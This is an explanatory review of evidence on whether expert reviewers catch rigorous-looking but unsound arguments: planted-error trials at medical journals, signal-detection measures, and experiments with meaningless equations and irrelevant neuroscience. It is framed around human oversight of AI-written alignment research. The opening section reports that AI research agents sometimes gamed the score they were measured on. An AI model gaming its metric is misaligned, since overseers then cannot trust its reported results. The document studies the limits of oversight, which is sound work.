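# How Well Expert Reviewers Detect Technical Arguments That Look Rigorous but Are Unsound

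## The question and how detection is measured

In peer review, specialists read technical work and judge it before other people rely on it. Journals, conferences and funding bodies use it to filter human research, and AI developers increasingly count on it for research that AI systems write. This use assumes that experts who read flawed AI-written research will notice the flaw. Investigators gave expert readers flawed manuscripts well before AI systems could write papers, so there is evidence on how safe that assumption is.

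AI companies have stated this assumption in their plans for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In August 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* proposed building AI systems to do this research while human researchers spent more of their time reviewing it, on the grounds that evaluating it is "substantially easier than producing it". Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the idea in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, partly with evidence from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Reviewing committees there agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions after a few hours' work on papers that had taken months to write. But agreement doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since two committees can agree because they overlooked the same error. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the submissions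 would also agree on 62.5% of them. Leike acknowledged that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work.

The need for checking has grown since then. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran their own experiments on an alignment problem, far outdid two human researchers on the chosen score, and sometimes gamed that score. Anthropic concluded that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, and that people would have to inspect both the results and the methods. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have human overseers who can detect and deal with anomalies. None of this shows that the overseers succeed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats human oversight as another verification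 stage whose reliability has to be demonstrated. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-written research is especially prone to errors that reviewers miss.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that is too hard, too long or too plentiful to check unaided. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most of these methods ultimately aim to help a judge identify errors, so they still need a judge who can recognise a real error when shown one. The methods also remain largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

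An argument is sound when its premises are true and its steps are valid. Otherwise it is unsound and does not establish its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, which is one reason unsound arguments go undetected. Formal trappings are a text's equations, notation, theorem layout, citations and technical vocabulary, whether or not they support the conclusion. Readers learn to associate them with soundness because sound technical work usually has them, but an unsound argument can have all of them too.

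### What referees do

A referee is an expert who judges a manuscript or proof for an editor or organiser. The referee usually writes a report listing major and minor issues, often with a recommendation to accept, revise or reject. Editors do not expect a referee to vouch for every line. *Reviewing manuscripts for scientific journals*, a guide for early-career scientists, tells them that they need not be expert in everything a manuscript contains and can tell the editor which parts need another reader. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* reports that the tasks that matter most for judging a clinical trial do not match the ones that journal editors most often request. A missed error can therefore mean that the referee examined the faulty step and found nothing wrong, or never examined it.

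Studies of reviewing often treat noticing a flaw, judging it fatal, and recommending rejection as the same event. Suppose a referee sees that a proof omits a case, thinks the author can easily supply it, and recommends minor revisions. If the theorem is false in that case, the referee noticed the flaw but misjudged how serious it was. A second referee who missed the flaw but recommended rejecting the paper as unoriginal would score better if detection were measured by recommendations.

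Data show a gap between noticing flaws and rejecting papers. Michael Callaham and colleagues (*JAMA*, 1998) compared reviewers' habits with their performance on a fictitious manuscript that contained flaws. How often reviewers recommended acceptance correlated poorly with how well they detected the flaws. In a trial of reviewer training at a general medical journal, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2004) accordingly recorded separately how many deliberate major errors reviewers identified and what proportion of reviewers recommended rejection.

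Judging whether a flaw is fatal is a separate skill from noticing it, because most errors are not fatal. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* graded 38 errors that journals had corrected in reports of medical trials. Six were major, meaning they affected the study's conclusions, 20 were minor and 12 were trivial. A referee who reported all 38 with equal emphasis would have noticed every error without showing the editor which six were major.

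A reviewer can correctly reject an argument for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues criticize research on scalable oversight for mostly measuring whether judges reach the right verdict and paying far less attention to whether they find the actual problem. A judge who rejects a bad proof because of an imaginary error in line 4, when the real one is in line 9, may well accept the next bad proof. Some recent studies of AI reviewers, language models that look for faults in other work, also check the reviewer's reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer names the requirement that the work violated.

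### Knowing where the errors are

To score a referee, an investigator has to know independently whether the text is sound. Investigators who study ordinary reviewing seldom know this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covered 22 randomised trials of ways to improve reviewing at biomedical journals. Twenty used manuscripts submitted in the usual way, so nobody had a full list of the errors in them. The other two used manuscripts with errors added.

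A planted error is a flaw that experimenters put into a text on purpose, so they know exactly how many errors they added and where, and can use the unaltered text as a comparison. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make naturally. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes typical alterations, such as reporting a speed-up of 2.25 times in the results as 2.5 times in the abstract, or adding a p-value of 0.08 to "significantly outperforms the baseline". An attentive reader can catch the first by comparing the two passages and the second by knowing the usual threshold for significance. An argument that follows consistently from a mistaken assumption contains no such contradiction. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues aimed for more serious errors by having language models rewrite passages of machine-learning papers to invalidate a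 central claim.

Planting flaws has two further problems. The host paper may contain errors of its own, and a reviewer who reports one gets no credit. Partly to reduce this risk, Xi and colleagues used papers accepted by a leading conference. The planted change may also not be a real flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of experiment designs, each with one design from a published paper and a copy with a methodological fault inserted. Graduate-level validators checked a sample, from which the team estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so the intended answer is doubtful for about one in seven.

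Errors discovered after publication occurred naturally and got past real referees with real stakes. They show that expert review can fail and how long a failure can last. They cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because the sample excludes both the errors that referees caught before publication and the errors that nobody has found. If the most convincing errors take the longest to find, the known cases will make undetected errors look easier to spot than they are. The records can also be poor. Xi and colleagues note that authors who withdraw a paper often do not specify what was wrong with it, and that critics on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, sometimes misread the work they criticise.

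Reviewers can avoid much of the argument over what counts as an error when a problem has a known answer or a machine can check the work. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. Proof assistants such as Lean are software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, which settles whether the formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses the claim they care about, and most research outside mathematics has no formal version to check.

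Flawed reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. Recchia and colleagues had a language model corrupt worked solutions to technical problems, and four of the 95 corrupted solutions they kept still reached the right answer. They also collected 648 model-written explanations that correctly stated whether a computer program worked, and programmers found problems in 323 of them. Answer keys can also be disputed. On 97 of 319 difficult medical questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered independently chose the option in the key. Some of those clinicians were surely wrong, but the disagreement does not show which.

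### Hits, false alarms and readiness to object

The detection rate is the share of known errors that a reviewer reports. False acceptance means judging unsound work to be sound, and a false alarm is a report of an error where there is none. These measures can vary independently. A reviewer who finds two of ten planted errors has a detection rate of 20%, but has not falsely accepted the paper if they judge it unsound because of either error.

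False-alarm rates need care because investigators divide by different totals. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines the rate as the share of a reviewer's objections to unaltered papers that a panel judged clearly false. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received a more structured prompt for machine-learning papers, its false objections fell from 12 to 9, but the rate rose from about 9% to 13% because its total objections fell from 131 to 69. The share of sound texts to which a reviewer objects is more useful for comparing detection with false alarms.

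A reviewer's catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes the extreme case of a reviewer that catches every fault by flagging every answer, and is therefore useless. It corrects for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate on matched correct answers from the catch rate. Signal detection theory, which describes how observers pick out a signal from noise, offers a measure that also separates a reviewer's willingness to complain from the ability to tell good work from bad.

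The theory supposes that each text leaves a reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Sound texts produce varying amounts, spread along a bell curve, and flawed texts produce a second bell curve of the same width, shifted upward if the reviewer can tell the difference at all. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

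d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of flawed texts to which the reviewer objects. The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a given proportion of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who objects equally often to flawed and sound texts has a d′ of 0, whatever the rate.

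A separate measure, the criterion c, gives the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines it as −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], so a higher value means more reluctance to object. Two invented reviewers show how the measures can differ. In the last two rows, each reviewer reads 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 are flawed.

| | Eager reviewer | Reluctant reviewer |
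|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| d′ | 0.52 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.37 | −0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.39 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Flawed manuscripts passed | 30 | 60 |
| Sound manuscripts challenged | 180 | 45 |

The two reviewers discriminate almost equally well, but the reluctant one needs more suspicion before objecting. An instruction to be stricter might make that reviewer behave much like the eager one. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with a wasted investigation. Subtracting each reviewer's false-alarm rate from their hit rate would favour the eager reviewer, by 50 points to 35. This result differs from d′ because d′ assumes bell curves of equal width, which cannot be tested with a single pair of rates per reviewer. d′ also cannot be calculated from rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, so investigators adjust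 the counts slightly first when results are that extreme.

A study that uses only flawed texts would show that one reviewer objected to 70% of them and the other to 40%. The first reviewer might be better at spotting flaws or just more inclined to object, and might even have objected to 70% of sound texts too. Researchers need sound control texts to distinguish these possibilities.

This distinction matters because the appearance of rigour could mislead reviewers either by making flawed work harder to distinguish from sound work or by moving their threshold for rejecting it. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects in five AI reviewers that checked restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. They varied how much verification was claimed in an account accompanying each recommendation. The reviewers caught nearly every error throughout, from 99.3% with no account to 100% with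 the most elaborate. In the most susceptible model, however, the rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more detailed, a harm that could not be detected from scores on the flawed items alone. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always on screen, so the result does not extend to errors that take work to uncover.

Another control is to show reviewers a flawed text beside its sound original and ask which is better, as Ebadian and colleagues did. A general tendency to object doesn't help here, because the reviewer must choose one of the two. Under the bell-curve model, both invented reviewers would choose correctly about 83% or 84% of the time. Reviewers can still favor whichever text comes first or second, so Ebadian and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound design in about 66% of single presentations,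 but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs.

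## Errors planted in medical manuscripts

Editors at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and the *BMJ* have tested hundreds of their own reviewers with manuscripts containing planted errors. Most of these manuscripts described randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups differ only in the treatment they receive. Such trials are suitable for testing reviewers because they have explicit rules that reviewers at a medical journal should know.

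### A fictitious migraine trial

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a fictitious trial that Baxt, Waeckerle, Berlin and Callaham, three of them editors at the *Annals*, wrote up in 1994. The manuscript reported that intravenous propranolol reduced the pain of acute migraine. It looked sound but contained 10 major and 13 minor errors.

One planted error was that the imaginary investigators tossed a coin at midnight to choose the next day's treatment. Every patient who arrived that day would receive the same treatment, so doctors who guessed it could choose whom to enrol. The investigators also gave no criteria for including patients, measured pain on an unvalidated scale and drew conclusions that their statistics did not support. Other errors were closer to sloppiness, such as duplicated tables and misspelt drug names.

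Two months before sending out the manuscript, the journal warned its reviewers that it would soon assess their performance, but did not say how or when. It sent the manuscript to 262 of them, and 203 returned reviews. These reviews left out 68% of the major errors and 75% of the minor ones, so the average reviewer named about three of the ten major errors.

Boudreau doubts that these figures show a broken system. The editors could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, so the figures are a lower bound on what reviewers noticed. They also used most of the journal's reviewers, whereas an editor with a real paper on migraine would look for reviewers who knew the subject. Only 15 of the 203 reviewers recommended acceptance. Boudreau calculates that if an editor drew three of the 203 at random, the chance that a majority would favour acceptance is about 1.5%.

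This calculation treats a request for revisions as a vote against the paper. It also depends heavily on the number of errors, because a manuscript with ten major errors is far easier to reject than a careful argument with a single false step. If each reviewer had a 32% chance of reporting any given major error, independently of the other errors and reviewers, a reviewer would report at least one of ten errors 98% of the time but a lone error only 32% of the time. Three reviewers would all miss the lone error 31% of the time. Real errors differ in difficulty and reviewers differ in skill, so these numbers are only illustrative.

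### Eight weaknesses in an accepted paper

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review*, started from a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, about cognitive impairment and mortality in older people. With its authors' consent, the researchers introduced eight weaknesses, including inconsistent statistics and misinterpreted findings.

Researchers tested whether reviewers find more of the weaknesses planted in a manuscript when editors hide the authors' names, or when reviewers have to sign their reports. They randomly assigned 420 reviewers to five groups with different combinations of these conditions, and 221 returned reports. Neither measure made a detectable difference. The groups found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 of the eight weaknesses.

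Reviewers in one group received the paper in the journal's usual way and did not know they were in a study. The researchers found no significant difference between them and the other reviewers. So reviewers probably didn't score low because they recognised a test and put in less effort, although the groups were small and the study could have missed a modest effect.

Hiding the authors' names may have changed the recommendations, however. Reviewers who did not know the names had half the odds of recommending rejection (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.3 to 1.0). If the effect is real, reviewers who knew the names were more willing to reject the paper without having found more wrong with it, which would reflect a lower threshold for rejection rather than a better ability to tell sound papers from unsound ones. But none of the trials at the two journals included a sound version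 for comparison, so they give detection rates without false-alarm rates.

### Three papers and 607 reviewers

The *BMJ* ran a much larger trial a few years later, mainly to find out whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They chose papers on ways of organising clinical work, such as medical records, so that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. They removed the authors' names and changed the titles and any mention of the study locations. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. They received the first paper before any training, the second two to three months after it, and the third about six months later.

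*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had reported. On average, reviewers detected 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing and peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper. Individual reviewers differed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to the same article.

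The slight rise over the three papers does not show that reviewers improved with practice. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who completed at least one more review, so the later averages come from a somewhat better group. The papers may also have differed in difficulty.

Reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. Randomisation is biased when the method of assigning patients lets the groups differ from the start, as the midnight coin toss could. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named this error. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors concerning the context of the study. This may be because randomisation is described in the methods section and is among the first things people learn to check in a trial report, while recognising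 an error about context takes knowledge that the manuscript does not supply.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in this trial spent an average of 117 minutes per review, and the others spent 109 minutes. The reviewers did not skim, and this is a realistic amount of time for a referee to spend, but it is not much time to check every number and inference in a paper.

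People also do poorly at finding errors that nobody planted. NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that cites a study in which 260 readers examined one report of a clinical trial. The report contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements or results that could not both be true. The readers missed 95% of them, so the average reader found about two. These readers were not acting as journal referees, and some of the discrepancies may have been trivial. But readers could establish a discrepancy by comparing two passages, without specialist knowledge.

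### What training changed

Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The full-day workshop covered what *BMJ* editors want from a review and how to critically appraise a randomised trial. The package contained the same materials, including a CD-ROM with exercises, for use at home. Participants liked both, and about four in five in each training group expected their reviews to improve.

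| | No training | Self-taught package | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, second paper (of 9) | 2.13 | 3.14 | 2.96 |
| Major errors found, third paper (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| Review quality, second paper (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 92% | 84% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more major error than untrained reviewers, but still missed about two thirds of them. Editors' ratings of the reviews rose by at most 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. By the third paper, the differences in errors found had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' performance on the first paper and for the number of comparisons.

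The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. The researchers considered all three papers very poor, so rejection was the right answer. But the trial included no sound paper, so it could not test whether the training simply made reviewers more likely to reject any paper.

Other attempts at training have done no better, though most investigators measured editors' ratings of the reviews rather than errors found. *Impact of interventions* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of reviews, with a wide margin of uncertainty. In one of the more ambitious efforts, newly recruited reviewers at the *Annals* discussed their first three reviews with an experienced colleague. Boudreau reports that editors later rated the mentored reviewers'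 work at about 3.5 out of 5 and the other reviewers' at about 3.4.

Much longer training might still help. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. But people who choose such training may already have been more careful readers.

### When the result is welcome

Reviewers judge a method partly by its results. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 reviewers a report of an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it. He drew the reviewers from the list of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a behaviourist journal, and behaviourists generally held that rewards do not reduce interest. Some reviewers read that the rewarded children had kept their interest, while others read the opposite, based on the same graph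 with two labels swapped. The introduction and methods were identical.

Reviewers rated the methods an average of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6 when the results suited their views, and 2.4 when they did not. They also gave more favourable recommendations to the version that suited their views.

The manuscript contained a real error that Mahoney had overlooked. According to the methods section, the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the table of results showed twelve children. Only 25% of the reviewers who read congenial results pointed out the problem, compared with 71.4% of those who read uncongenial ones. Based on the number of reviews returned, that is 3 of 12 and 10 of 14 reviewers.

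With groups this small, a few unusually attentive reviewers could account for much of the gap. Among reviewers who read ambiguous results, 53.8% noticed the error when the discussion favoured the behaviourist view and 28.6% when it opposed it. If reviewers simply scrutinised unwelcome conclusions harder, the second figure should have been higher.

Science News' *Journal bias* describes a larger test with deliberate errors, which Emerson, Leopold and colleagues ran in 2008 and 2009. They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued treatment for another 24 hours. One regimen worked better in one version of the manuscript, while neither clearly did in the other. Doctors were still debating which regimen to use, so either result should have mattered to them. Apart from the results,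 the two versions were identical, with five subtle errors in the same places.

The researchers sent the manuscript to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, who had agreed to receive a test paper at some point but did not know that this was it, and 210 replied. Reviewers who read the positive version found an average of 0.41 of the five errors (about 8%), and those who read the no-difference version found 0.85 (about 17%). Reviewers also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both, and 97.3% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80.0% for the no-difference version.

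Most of the difference in recommendations came from one journal, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% of reviewers favoured publishing the positive version and 71% the no-difference version. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a gap that could be due to chance. The result for errors is harder to dismiss than Mahoney's because the sample was three times as large and the researchers had chosen the errors in advance. A simple possible explanation is that readers wonder what went wrong when a trial finds no difference, so they check the methods, but have less reason to do so when they see a clear benefit.

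Science News also reports an older experiment in which the manuscript's language had a similar effect. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, and colleagues gave Scandinavian reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. The reviewers rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the errors Riis had planted in it. English may have given the paper authority because the leading journals use it, and the reviewers may also have found it harder to read critically in English.

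### Acceptance without review

A flawed paper can also get into print because nobody reviewed it. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), John Bohannon sent versions of a fabricated cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, many from a list of publishers that a librarian had identified as predatory. The paper reported that a chemical from lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its own graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells had also been exposed to alcohol, which kills cells, while the comparison cells had not. The journals accepted 157 versions and rejected 98, and Bohannon saw no sign of review in about 60% of these decisions. Of the 106 journals that did some reviewing, 70% accepted the paper. That is about 74 of the 157 acceptances, so most of the acceptances cannot be blamed on reviewers. Most of the reviewers commented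 only on layout, formatting and language. They recognised any of the scientific problems in only 36 cases, and in 16 of those the editor accepted the paper anyway. The reviewers at these journals did badly, but nobody knows how many were experts, and Bohannon did not test subscription journals.

### Stopping after enough to reject

A low detection rate may also arise because a referee who has found fatal flaws has little reason to look for more. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, gave an example in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had reviewed a *BMJ* paper without knowing that the journal had put eight errors into it; from her description, it was almost certainly the one that Godlee and colleagues used. She told the editors that the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller report, but they never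 asked for one. Greenhalgh complained that the journal's staff treated reviewing as spotting errors, whereas she saw it as interpretation and judgement. Schroter and colleagues concede that some of their own reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

In the 2008 analysis by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did. Under 40% of them named the biased randomisation, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. If most errors went unreported because reviewers stopped once they had a reason to reject, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection should have listed more errors, since they had not found a reason to stop and had to tell the authors what to fix.

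Among reviewers who later completed at least one more review, 30% did not recommend rejecting the first paper, and among those who dropped out the figure was 42%. Given the 40% ceiling, more than 18% of all the reviewers neither recommended rejecting the paper nor mentioned its biased randomisation, which was the error that reviewers found most often.

The comparison is much less informative about the reviewers who did recommend rejection. Some of those who did not mention the biased randomisation may have seen it and thought their other objections were enough. Their true detection rate could be well above the recorded one, and these trials cannot show by how much. Causation could also run either way. Finding a serious error is a reason to reject, but a reviewer who already dislikes a paper may search harder for errors, as Mahoney's results suggest.

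The antibiotic manuscript gives a cleaner test because almost everyone who read its positive version wanted to publish it. Hardly any of those reviewers can have stopped early because they had found enough to reject it, yet they reported fewer than one in ten of the errors. They may have noticed some of the others and thought them too small to mention. The errors were subtle, and the trial was otherwise well designed.

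Greenhalgh's own case also shows the limits of the explanation. If her three flaws were among the eight planted ones, she scored above the average of about two. Stopping alone could produce that average only if most reviewers saw many flaws and wrote down just one or two.

Editors could resolve much of this uncertainty by planting a single fatal error in each manuscript, because a reviewer who stopped after finding it would still get full marks. Boudreau similarly suggests that the editors could have varied the number of errors in the migraine paper, perhaps down to none, and measured how the rejection rate changed. The version without errors would also have provided the missing false-alarm rate.

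## A meaningless equation added to an abstract

The Scandinavian reviewers in Riis's experiment thought more highly of the same paper when they read it in English. Equations may lend a paper authority in a similar way. Kimmo Eriksson, a Swedish mathematician who moved into social science in mid-career, found that researchers there often used mathematics in ways he considered illegitimate, sometimes just to make a paper look impressive. He wrote that referees in pure mathematics do not tolerate passages whose meaning is obscure. *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether other readers tolerate them.

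### Two abstracts and 200 readers

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.50 each for about five minutes' work. All of them reported having a postgraduate degree (12% a doctorate, the rest a master's). About a third had read more than 100 research reports.

Everyone read two real abstracts from well-cited papers. One described food sharing among the Meriam, a people of the Torres Strait in Australia who fish, collect shellfish and hunt turtles. The other described how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Participants rated the quality of each piece of research from 0 to 100. For half of them, the foraging abstract ended with an extra sentence, and for the other half the criminal-record abstract did. The sentence announced a mathematical model "to describe sequential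 effects" and gave its equation:

T_PP = T_0 − f·T_0·d_f² − f·T_P·d_f

Eriksson had adapted the sentence from a 1984 paper on reaction times. In that field, sequential effects are the influence of one trial on a person's response in the next. Neither abstract mentions sequential effects or any quantity that the symbols could represent, and the sentence does not define the symbols. A reader therefore cannot tell what the equation predicts or whether it is correct.

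For each participant, Eriksson subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. Each abstract included the equation for half of the participants, so a general preference for one of the two topics largely cancels out. The table gives the average differences, along with 95% confidence intervals and effect sizes calculated from the standard deviations he reported. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

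| Field of degree | Participants | Rating advantage with equation (95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 (−5.9 to 3.3) | −0.07 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 (−5.5 to 11.5) | 0.19 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 (2.0 to 11.2) | 0.31 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 (5.4 to 22.4) | 0.60 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 (1.8 to 7.6) | 0.22 |

The equation raised ratings by about five points out of 100 on average, a small effect by the usual conventions. Individual differences were much larger, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so many participants preferred the abstract without the equation. Part of that spread comes from participants liking one topic better, which makes the effect sizes somewhat too low.

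The effect differed between fields by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Participants with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated abstracts with the equation no higher on average than those without it. The confidence interval for this group excludes an advantage as large as the 6.6 points found in the humanities and social sciences, but it doesn't exclude a small one.

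Eriksson's summary also lists medicine among the fields without the effect, but 16 participants from medicine are too few to support that. Their results are compatible with no effect and with an effect larger than the one in the humanities. In a group that small, even an average advantage of 6.6 points for the abstract with the equation would not have been statistically significant.

Experience reading research did not visibly reduce the effect, as participants who had read over 100 reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson suspects that mathematical skill matters instead, since people without it cannot easily tell that an equation is meaningless. He did not test this, and people with science degrees may differ from the other participants in many other ways.

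### Quality ratings and error detection

Eriksson did not ask his participants to look for errors, and they were not refereeing work in their own fields. He knew that the added sentence was nonsense, but his data do not show which participants noticed. A participant could have seen that the equation was out of place and still thought highly of the research, or could reasonably have assumed that the full paper explained the symbols. A referee has the full paper and can ask the authors what they mean. The ratings therefore cannot be converted into a rate of detection or false acceptance.

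The experiment also lacked a control sentence without an equation. The altered abstract was longer, and *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people judged longer explanations more satisfying. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that people even prefer explanations that add an empty label for the thing explained. Length is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because it should have impressed the science graduates too, unless they also marked the abstract down because the added sentence was nonsense. But participants may have responded to the claim that the researchers had built a model, rather than to the equation itself. A control sentence that mentioned the model only in words would have separated the effect of the equation from the effects of length and of mentioning a model.

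No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The best available check is a series of experiments that used irrelevant neuroscience instead of a meaningless equation, which many groups have repeated.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good and others were circular, and each came with or without irrelevant neuroscience. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of the items, about the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The circular one was that people make more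 mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. The irrelevant addition was that brain scans link the curse to frontal-lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The novices and the students rated circular explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, so taking a course in the subject was apparently not enough to prevent the effect, although 22 students is a small sample. Adding neuroscience did not raise the experts' ratings of circular explanations, and they rated good explanations lower when these were padded with it.

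Unlike Eriksson's experiment, this one included good and bad versions of the same thing, so it can help show whether trappings make readers worse at telling the two apart or just more generous. In a replication with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of good and bad explanations alike. Väth and colleagues found a similar result in an online study of 430 people, 84 of whom had at least a doctorate in neuroscience or a related field. The neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and there was no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower threshold for approval than a loss of discrimination.

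Classroom data from Väth and colleagues suggest the opposite. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge item on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the circular one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. The gap between good and bad therefore shrank from 0.87 to 0.21, mostly because students rated the good explanation lower when it included neuroscience. This was a single item, the results varied a lot from year to year, and the researchers did not fit a statistical model to them. Still, the data suggest that irrelevant technical material can make a good argument harder to recognize, as well as make a bad one look better.

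Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, who combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople. The effect was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they judged how convincing something was or gave a verdict as mock jurors. A referee's task is closer to giving a verdict, so the effect on referees may be smaller than the best-known experiments suggest.

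McCabe and Castel made a related claim about pictures in 2008, reporting that an image of a brain made the accompanying text more credible. After trying and failing to build on this result, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. They combined these with the original data and concluded, in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, that the image had little or no influence. Farah and Hook (2013) reached much the same conclusion from the wider literature in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that brain pictures added nothing to the effect of the words. So readers do not approve of everything that looks scientific.

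This history is a reason for caution about Eriksson's result, which rests on one experiment and came out as he had predicted. In Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*, the blogger Neuroskeptic praised the 2008 neuroscience paper but warned that findings which confirm what people already believe have a seductive allure of their own. That warning applies to Eriksson's result too, because many scientists already believe that their colleagues are too easily impressed by mathematics.

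### Why equations can both impress and deter

In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), the marketing professor J. Scott Armstrong reported an early experiment on difficult writing. Across ten management journals, he found a correlation of about 0.7 between a journal's prestige and how hard its articles were to read. Because the journals could differ in other ways, he also rewrote four passages to be easier or harder to read without changing their content. The 32 faculty members who read them rated the research as more competent when the prose was harder.

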